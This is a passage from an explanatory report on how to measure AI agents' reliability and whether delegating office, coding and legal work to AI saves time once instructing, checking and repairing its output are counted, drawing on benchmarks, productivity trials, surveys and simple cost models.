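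The severity of each error should be graded separately. The accounts office might call an unmatched invoice a minor error and a duplicate payment a serious one. Rabanser and colleagues weight each broken rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to the harm. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of cases shouldn't earn a high score for the other 99%. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

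The team's twelve measurements cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The leaderboard shows how much 15 agents varied on each, where the best possible score is 1.

| Measurement | What the tester compares or counts | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency of actions | Kinds of action on repeated runs | 0.77–0.90 |
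| Consistency of order | Order of actions on repeated runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency of resources | Cost, time and computing on repeated runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, against normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy after changes to data formats or tools, against normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded requests, against the originals | 0.76–0.96 |
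| Calibration | Stated confidence against actual success | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Confidence in right answers against confidence in wrong ones | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result, subtracted from one | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm severity | Average harm when the agent breaks a rule, subtracted from one | 0.39–0.88 |

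Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The order can matter even when every run succeeds. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave the customer paying for an item they won't receive. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same developer. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

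The newest models in the updated study are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University reports that the added models continued the earlier pattern, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The leaderboard uses only 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, and it isn't a ranking of current models.

A change of model is the main reason to repeat the whole test. The office should compare the old and new results task by task, because the two models may fail on different tasks even if their averages are similar. If accuracy on 100 tasks rises from 90% to 92%, the new model may have fixed seven old failures and introduced five new ones. Staff who still focus on the kinds of invoice the old model got wrong could then miss the new errors. It is also worth testing occasionally between announced changes,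 since a provider can alter a service without telling its users.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known public measure of what agents can do. The organisation pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and uses their times to measure difficulty. Agents then attempt each task several times. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed on half its attempts. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success on 80% of attempts. Neither figure is the time an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

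METR gets the 50% and 80% horizons from one fitted curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

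*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% figure because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough illustration of how quickly the usable task length can shrink when a user needs high reliability.

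The November 2026 figures are much higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than any one model's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for them were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every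 variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A user who sorts tasks only by how long they take staff may group tasks that are easy for AI with ones that are hard.

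METR's newer tests include work that needs judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR does rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how well a model will do a day's work whose value depends on someone's judgement. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear.

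### Why published scores overstate usable work

METR lists several reasons not to read its time horizons as hours of office work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people it timed were skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who already knows the project. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse under *holistic grading*, which judges the work as a whole rather than by an automatic score.

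Automatic grading can produce scores that are too high or too low. *SWE-bench Verified* contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. These faults don't reliably cancel out, so it's hard to tell from a high score how well a model would handle a new problem in a private codebase.

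FrontierCode 2.0 judges a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This standard is closer to real use, and Claude Fable 5.2 met it only about half the time. The accounts office can apply the same idea by grading each output on whether it is correct and, separately, on whether the staff could use it without changes. If the assistant matches an invoice correctly but explains the match in a way the auditor can't follow, the output passes only on correctness.

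Current models also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. One research group's work is a narrow sample, but any organisation could run this kind of test on its own tasks.

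In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used scores on Epoch's index to estimate METR-style time horizons at 80% success, then compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the strongest models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

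Naam's estimate is probably too high, because METR's November figures reach 27 hours only at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, which is still about 25 times OpenAI's internal figure. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has said its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more verifiable. The size of the gap is uncertain, but a user would be unwise to expect a published horizon to apply to everyday work.

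### Does reliability lag behind ability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability is improving much more slowly than accuracy. But METR observes very similar trends in the length of tasks that agents can complete at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. If agents can complete increasingly long tasks with 80% success, their reliability seems unlikely to be lagging.

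Both could be right, because they measure different things. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double together. Someone who keeps delegating the same hour-long job would then see fewer failures with each new model. But someone who switches to jobs as long as each new model's 50% horizon would still see half of them fail.

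Princeton kept its tasks fixed, so if METR is right, the agents should have become more reliable on them. One possible explanation is that the agents went from always failing many tasks to sometimes completing them. If success on a task rises from 0 to 70%, accuracy goes up but the task's consistency score falls from 1 to 0.16. A later rise from 70% to 100% would improve both. Princeton's reliability score also includes the order of actions, resource use and the quality of confidence ratings, none of which affects a time horizon. An agent could therefore complete more tasks without improving on any of these.

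METR's evidence that the 50% and 80% horizons grow in parallel is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was between five and six times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, six months later, the figures were about 12 hours and a little over one hour, a ratio of around ten. The fitted curve may have created this apparent lag in the 80% horizon, because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, which reduced the ratio to about four.

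In the same analysis, a curve with one steepness for all models best predicted results that METR had held back. This fits parallel trends, but a shared steepness forces the two horizons to grow at the same rate, so this curve can't be used to test whether they do.

Applying both methods to the same current models and tasks could settle much of this. METR already runs each task several times, so the same kind of data could show the maximum task length at which an agent succeeds on every run. If that length has grown as fast as the 50% horizon, Princeton's result is probably due more to its choice of tasks and the other components of its score. Slower growth would mean that agents are attempting longer tasks without becoming more dependable at them.

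## Working out whether delegation saves time once checking is counted

An error-prone assistant helps if verifying its output is faster than doing the work. Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents, gave this rule in May 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Finding a product that meets a long list of specifications might take an afternoon, for instance, while checking one suggested product against the list takes a few minutes. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether an assistant is worth using, since an assistant can save hours despite being wrong one time in five, or lose time overall despite being wrong only one time in a hundred. Errors hardly matter in some uses, such as asking for ideas or criticism.

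The rule is a good first test, but it leaves out the time spent writing instructions and fixing the errors the check finds, as well as the consequences of the errors it misses.

### A model of the cost

Six quantities are enough for a more complete calculation. The values here are for an invented office job that would take the user 60 minutes to do alone.

- *g*, the time it takes to instruct the assistant: 5 minutes
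- *v*, the time it takes to check the output: 15 minutes
- *e*, the chance that the output contains an error: 20% or 5%
- *d*, the catch rate of the check: 70%
- *r*, the time it takes to repair an error once the check has found it: 40 minutes
- *L*, the loss from an escaped error, converted into minutes: 300

With checking, the average total of time and losses is *g* + *v* + *e*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. The user always spends *g* on the instructions and *v* on the check. If there is an error, the check either finds it, and the user spends *r* on the repair, or misses it, and somebody suffers the loss *L*. Without checking, every error escapes, so the average total is *g* + *eL*.

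Subtracting one formula from the other shows that checking is worthwhile when *v* is less than *ed*(*L* − *r*). The right-hand side is the average saving from a check, which is the chance of finding an error (*ed*) multiplied by the amount saved by repairing it instead of bearing its consequences (*L* − *r*).

At an error rate of 20%, checked delegation takes 20 + 0.2 × (28 + 90), or 43.6 minutes, on average. Unchecked delegation takes 5 + 0.2 × 300, or 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the job alone. At an error rate of 5%, unchecked delegation is faster, taking 20 minutes rather than 25.9, because checking adds 15 minutes to every job and prevents an average loss of about nine. The two options take the same time at an error rate of 8.2%.

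| Error rate and loss | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check | Do it alone, no errors | Do it alone, 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 300 minutes | 65 | 43.6 | 60 | 66 |
| 5%, 300 minutes | 20 | 25.9 | 60 | 66 |
| 20%, 3,000 minutes | 605 | 205.6 | 60 | 120 |
| 5%, 3,000 minutes | 155 | 66.4 | 60 | 120 |

The loss from an escaped error matters at least as much as the error rate. If *L* is 3,000 minutes (50 hours), the break-even error rate for checking falls from 8.2% to 0.7%, so the user should check the work of even a very good assistant. Even with checking, though, delegation may not save time. At a 5% error rate, checked delegation comes to 66.4 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for doing the job alone. Under Narayanan's rule, the user would have delegated this job, since checking it takes a quarter as long as doing it.

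That comparison assumes that the user never makes a mistake. If 2% of the user's own work contains an error that escapes, doing the job alone takes an average of 60 + 0.02 × 3,000, or 120 minutes, and checked delegation is much faster. People tend to leave their own errors out of the calculation, partly because nobody has counted them. The accounts office that tests an assistant on last year's invoices could also test its staff on them to estimate their error rate.

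The catch rate is probably the hardest quantity to know, and it is often low and variable. In the case that takes 66.4 minutes, a catch rate of 50% would raise the total to 96 minutes and one of 90% would cut it to 36.8. A user who is unsure of the catch rate can run the calculation at both ends of the plausible range. If delegation saves time at both ends, the user doesn't need a more exact figure.

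A rare loss may also not show up in a user's average. If 5% of jobs contain an error and checking catches 70% of those errors, an error escapes in 1.5% of jobs. A user has about a 55% chance of doing 40 jobs without an escaped error, and could conclude that each job takes around 22 minutes when an error in the next one might lose a week's work.

The model omits false alarms, in which a reviewer spends time repairing something that was right. If that happens with one correct output in ten, and each false alarm takes as long as a real repair, it adds nearly four minutes to the average job at a 5% error rate. The model also counts only the user's working time. An agent that runs for an hour adds nothing to the total if the user does something else meanwhile, but adds an hour if the user watches throughout.

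Nobody will do this arithmetic before every request, but a rough estimate of the six quantities is worthwhile for a use that will be repeated. Narayanan also advises picking specific uses with known benefits and risks and repeating them, instead of turning to AI on impulse. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* offers a quicker method that considers only how much harm an error would do and how much work checking takes. For generated images, errors do little harm and a glance is enough to check. Code varies on both, depending on who asks for it and what it will control. The jobs to avoid, or to change first, are those where errors do serious harm and checking takes a lot of work. Cook's consultancy sells help with this, but the advice agrees with the formulas.

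### What happened when OpenAI counted the review time

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation with measured times. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared unlabelled results from AI models and a professional. On average across the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional took 404 minutes to do the task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time.

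The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 took about 4.5, so GPT-5 was 90 times as fast before counting review. But suppose a professional asks GPT-5 for an attempt, spends 109 minutes reviewing it, and does the whole task by hand in the 61% of cases where the attempt isn't good enough. The average time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the professional instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39 times.

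Whether the model gets one try or several, delegation saves time only if the model's success rate exceeds the time needed to generate and review its output divided by the time a human needs to do the task, which is about 28% here. The older GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time. A single try with it slowed the work to 0.87 times the normal speed, and repeated tries slowed it to 0.46 times. Trying again therefore makes sense only with a model above the threshold.

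The calculation's standard for success is too strict, because it counts an attempt as a failure unless it beats the professional's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5 attempts that had lost, the experts most often rated them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the professional tried the model once per task and redid only the unusable attempts, at most 18% of all tasks, the work would go about 2.2 times as fast.

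The calculation overstates the model's benefit in other ways too. It assumes that the reviewer catches every bad attempt and that nobody spends time writing instructions, although the tasks came with detailed ones and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. It also leaves out the losses from catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of the losing attempts as catastrophic, for faults such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. That is up to 1.8% of all tasks. If reviewers missed three in ten of these, an average loss of about 134 hours for each one missed would cancel out the 44 minutes per task that a single try saves. A wrong diagnosis could plausibly lead to a loss that large, though a badly laid-out spreadsheet very rarely would.

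OpenAI sells the models. The 1.12 and 1.39 are also out of date, because GPT-5 is now well behind the best models. The review time should stay accurate for longer. Even a model whose every attempt was good enough would make these professionals only 3.6 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes reviewing each one. Once every attempt is good enough, a better model saves more time only if it shortens the review or gives the professional good grounds to skip it.

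### Trials with working programmers

A calculation from averages can miss how people use an assistant in practice. The best-known direct measurement is a randomised trial by the nonprofit METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

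The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to finish 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger time savings, of 39% and 38%. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

These projects had high quality standards, and the measured times include changes that human reviewers asked for. The trial therefore mostly compared the time spent instructing the AI and checking and repairing its work with the time needed to do the job without it, with few errors getting past review in either case. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the time they spent prompting for and checking the rejected ones was wasted. They also knew their code extremely well, so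 they worked fast on their own, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

Checking, which commentators often blame for the slowdown, appears to explain only part of it. In screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the programmers' time. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, so a programmer who could trust every line would still need about 108. Prompting, waiting and idle time also contributed. However, the recordings cover only some of the tasks, and the slowdown could plausibly be between 2% and 39%. At the low end, checking could account for all of it.

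The result is also old, and METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on task time.

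METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said these included jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

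The evidence fits a slowdown for experts on familiar code in early 2025 and a speed-up of unknown size by the end of that year. Neither trial covers the assistants of December 2026, which are much stronger, so it would be odd to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about them.

The trial's method will stay useful longer than its result, and an individual can copy it. A user could write down the next 30 tasks of a suitable kind, toss a coin for each to decide whether to delegate it, and record the total time to a finished result, including checking and repairs. Thirty tasks are enough to detect only a large difference, but METR's programmers misjudged the effect by almost 40 percentage points, so even a rough measurement may well be more accurate than an impression. The method requires the user to choose the tasks before tossing the coin and then to follow the result. METR's participants increasingly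 refused to follow their random assignments.

Results also differ between kinds of work. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, contrasts METR's first trial with a large field study of customer support. The support staff became about 14% more productive with an AI assistant, though novices gained far more and veterans hardly gained. Frey attributes the gains to standardised questions, which make answers easy to judge and so quick to check. The novices were presumably also slower without the assistant, so it could save them more time.

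### Surveys of time spent correcting

Survey results are usually less favourable than the model's. The most quoted figure, from Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, is that rework cancels 37% of the time AI saves. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people at large organisations for the report in November 2025. Workday makes software for personnel and finance departments.

The 37% is the time respondents spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from other people, as a share of the time AI saved them. According to the method at the back of the report, respondents estimated both weekly amounts by ticking ranges, and the researchers added up the midpoints to get the two totals. The figure leaves out the time people spend checking and fixing their own assistant's work, so it does not show that they lose over a third of their savings that way, as many readers will assume.

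Workday also states that only 14% of employees consistently get a net benefit from AI. This seems inconsistent with a loss of 37% of the time saved, which would still leave most of it. Workday split employees into four groups by whether they were high or low on time saved and on time spent fixing, and the 14% are probably those in the best group. Someone who saves six hours a week and spends three fixing the output could easily fall outside that group and still save three hours overall.

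Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several surveys in which other companies asked more directly about checking.

| Sponsor and what it sells | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Foxit, document software | Executives save 4.6 hours a week and spend 4 hours 20 minutes validating AI output; other users save 3.6 hours and spend 3 hours 50 minutes |
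| Sage, accounting software | 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% spend more than 30 |
| Insightsoftware, accounting software | Most save one to five hours a week; checking creates extra work frequently for 20% and sometimes for 63% |

Taken at face value, Foxit's figures mean that executives save 16 minutes a week after checking and other users lose 14. But a person who says that AI saves 3.6 hours a week may already have subtracted the checking time, in which case this calculation subtracts it twice. Finance staff spend much of their time checking anyway, so it is hard to believe that AI alone accounts for the 30 hours a week of verification in Sage's figures.

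All of these numbers are people's estimates of their own time, which METR's programmers got badly wrong. Their error made AI look more helpful than it was, whereas a survey about the burden of checking could lead people to overstate that burden. The sponsors also have products to sell. For example, Sage's report concludes that finance departments need AI they can review and explain, and Sage wants to sell them AI of that kind. The surveys are decent evidence that many people notice the time they spend checking, but poor evidence of how much time it takes.

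### Costs that fall on someone else

In the cost model, the person who saves time by delegating also bears the loss from any errors. At work, these are often different people. Suppose a colleague bears the loss in the job with a 20% error rate and a loss of 300 minutes. A sender who doesn't check spends five minutes and saves 55, while the colleague loses 60 minutes on average. A sender who checks spends 25.6 minutes, including repairs, and the colleague loses an average of 18. Checking reduces their combined total from 65 minutes to 43.6, but the sender saves more time by not checking.

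*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. The term spread through a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States by BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 40% had received such work in the previous month and spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

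The two sums agree only if the $186 applies just to the employees who receive workslop. It would come to about $22 million a year for all 10,000 staff, and about $9 million for 40% of them.

A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline, since recipients also lost time to bad work before AI existed. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine, an accountancy publication, that the nearly two hours per instance is about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for only about a sixth of the time, and if the $186 covers the whole two hours, the part due to AI is nearer $32. The 20 minutes isn't very reliable either, because recipients were guessing about work they never saw. But the extra time due to AI is the right quantity to ask about, and most accounts of the survey leave it out.

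*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey with a similar pattern, in which 38% of US desk workers had received workslop and estimated that it took them 3.4 hours a month. Recipients find it hard to protect themselves, the paper explains, because employees tend to treat AI as a private assistant and don't always mention using it. Those who do risk losing their colleagues' trust and looking less competent. A recipient who doesn't know that AI wrote a document can't decide how carefully to check it.

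Workslop also comes from senior staff. In the BetterUp survey, according to Accounting Today, 40% of it passed between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% went to teams from their managers or from people higher up.

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the future work that a hasty shortcut creates. *AI Debt* (2026) extends the idea to AI output that people produce faster than they check it, and notes that the resulting work often falls to someone else. The paper therefore argues for measuring the time saved across a whole workflow. This matters most when a document has many readers. If ten people each spend 15 minutes checking the same report, the organisation has spent two and a half hours on checks that the sender could have done once, and probably faster, because the sender knows where the material came from.

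### Does checking cancel the saving in law?

Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer in Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible once the work of checking its output by hand is subtracted from the efficiency gain. Lawyers need to check because they have a duty not to mislead the court, and an error they miss can bring a fine, a lost case or a ruined reputation. Yuvaraj expects any gain in efficiency to bring a correspondingly greater need to check, because AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and lawyers can't see how the models reach their answers but must stand behind every word. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis.

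*Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an article on the legal technology site LLRX, gives the example of an assistant that does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the claim, which the article says could easily take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case. The article doesn't say where that figure comes from, and whether delegation saves time depends almost entirely on it. At six minutes per case, the check would take two and a half hours.

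A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the paper has no data on how long lawyers take to do anything. It also argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that people make mistakes too. The argument about existing checks is strong, because a lawyer who does the research by hand also has to read the cases, so that reading is part of the original ten hours and not extra time. But the article gives no timings to show that editing is faster. A commenter with over three decades in practice answers that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and case indexes don't cause. The commenter adds that the lawyer must also look for what the assistant left out.

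In the cost model, Yuvaraj is right that a large *L* makes checking necessary at almost any error rate, but checking would take as long as the work it replaces only if the lawyer needed a very thorough check. In the office example with a loss of 3,000 minutes and a 5% error rate, raising the catch rate from 70% to 99% would justify up to 43 extra minutes of checking. If the check took that much longer, the total for delegation would again be 66.4 minutes, against 60 for doing the job alone. So the paradox holds where near-perfect checking is slow and the lawyer's own work is nearly free of errors. If the lawyer's own error rate is 2%, the total for delegation is still much lower than for doing the job alone.

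Nobody seems to have measured either quantity for lawyers, and the answer surely differs between tasks. A lawyer with the judgment open can confirm a quotation in a minute, but may have to repeat the research to tell whether a memo has missed an important line of cases.

Professional rules also affect whether delegation saves time. Under Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association, lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that most lawyers have no such evidence for their particular tool and task, so they must either check everything or accept a serious risk. A lawyer with good test results can therefore save more time than a colleague who uses the same tool without them. The evidence has to match the task, because a tool that quotes accurately may still overstate what a case decided.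 It also has to be for the current model, since earlier results no longer apply once the model changes.

Some of the checking falls on the courts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that their burden is growing because they receive more filings, with more citations in each. Even if every lawyer saved time, the legal system as a whole might not. A report discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a site on law and policy, makes a related point about litigation, where the two sides are in an arms race. If AI halves the time needed to write a brief, each side may write more of them, and the other side has to read them all.

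### Does checking grow with the size of the job?

Assistants can take on longer jobs every few months, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the time people spend on instructions and checks will stay the same. The paper treats a job as a series of *E* decisions and divides human effort into specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the job into pieces. A fraction ν of the decisions is *novel*, meaning that the assistant can't reliably guess what the user wants, so the user has to specify it. Verification, correction and decomposition each take a certain amount of time per decision, written as *c*ᵥ, *c*_c and *c*_d. Total human effort is then (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*_c + *c*_d) × *E*.

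In this model, doubling the length of a job doubles the human effort, however good the assistant is. A better assistant reduces only the multiplier in the brackets. In the office example, instructions and checks take 20 minutes for a 60-minute job and 200 minutes for a ten-hour one, so the user can never be more than three times as fast. That is fairly close to the limit of 3.6 in OpenAI's data.

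Liang acknowledges that the linear growth follows from the assumptions and proves nothing by itself. The multiplier can also fall a long way. In the paper's simulations, a more capable assistant that corrects many of its own errors cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, on a scale where specifying one novel decision takes 1. Reliability can have an even larger effect. A user might want each stretch of work between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. If the assistant gets 99% of steps right, the user must check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a job of 1,000 steps. At 99.9%, a check every 223 steps is enough, or fewer than five in the whole job. That reduction of about nine-tenths probably matters more to the user than the fact that checking still grows in proportion to the job.

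The weakest assumption is that verifying more output always takes more human inspection. It is reasonable for a strategy paper or a medical summary, which a person has to read. It fails where a computer can do the checking, as Liang acknowledges and as happened with the Lean proofs and the rewrite of Bun. A person then only has to confirm that the theorem or the tests express what people want. This still takes someone who understands the subject, but a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

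## Choosing which outputs to check

When a computer can't check the outputs, a person has to read them, and an assistant can easily produce more than anyone has time to read. The reviewer can prioritize the outputs that would do the most harm if they were wrong, or those the assistant is least sure about. The reviewer can also check a random sample, which is an inefficient way to find errors but the only way to estimate how many remain among outputs that nobody suspected.

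### What it costs to skip some of the work

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the outputs they read. If they read everything, 15 errors remain. If they read a random half, about 25 errors remain in the unread half and they miss seven or eight in the half they read, so about 32 remain in total.

If the assistant states its confidence in each output, the reviewer can instead read the half it is least confident about. Suppose that half contains 80% of the errors, or 40. The reviewer finds 28 of them and misses 12. The other 10 errors are in the unread half, so 22 remain undetected.

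Reading only the least confident half of the outputs lets seven more errors through than reading all 1,000, but at 15 minutes per output it saves 125 hours. In the office example from the previous section, where an escaped error wastes 300 minutes and a repair takes 40, the seven extra errors add about 30 hours, so reading only half makes sense. If an escaped error wastes 3,000 minutes, they add about 345 hours, and the reviewer should read everything. The reviewer could also spend the saved time reading the least confident half more carefully. If the catch rate on that half were 88%, no more errors would escape than if the reviewer had read all 1,000 with a catch rate of 70%.

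If there are *E* errors, a share *c* of them is in the part the reviewer reads, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors in that part, then *E*(1 − *cd*) errors escape. The share *c* depends on the assistant's discrimination. The table assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Discrimination (AUROC) | Share of errors in the least confident half | Errors that escape, out of 50 |
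|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 80% | 22 |
| 0.65 | 70% | 25–26 |
| 0.57 | 60% | 29 |
| 0.54 | 55% | 31 |
| 0.50 (chance) | 50% | 32–33 |

The most accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard had a discrimination of 0.54. On these assumptions, a reviewer who checked the half of its outputs with the lowest confidence would catch fewer than two more errors than one who checked a random half.

A reviewer who can read only a small share of the work needs a more specific measure. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors a reviewer would reach, averaged over every possible amount of review. It therefore gives as much weight to a reviewer who reads 80% of the output as to one who reads 5%. One of their tests compared two ways of scoring a small model's confidence on school mathematics problems. The AUROC results didn't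 establish that either was better, but at 5% review one found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. An office that can check only 5% of its outputs should therefore measure how many errors fall within the 5% it would check.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The cost model in the previous section also gives a rule for sorting outputs by stakes. In the office example, with a 5% error rate, checking an output is worthwhile when an undetected error would lose the office more than about 469 minutes, or nearly eight hours. An office can estimate that loss for each kind of output before the assistant produces any, without relying on the assistant's assessment of its own work.

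Errors usually do more damage when nobody can undo them. A wrong figure in an internal draft takes a few minutes to correct, but a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) lists factors for deciding which of an agent's actions should go to a person. Consequence and reversibility come first, and the list also includes how unusual the case is and how good the evidence is.

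Review tiers are a simple way to apply this. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three for scientific work done by agents, and an accounts office could adapt them.

| Level of review | Example in an accounts office |
|---|---|
| Automated checks only | Expense codes for small purchases |
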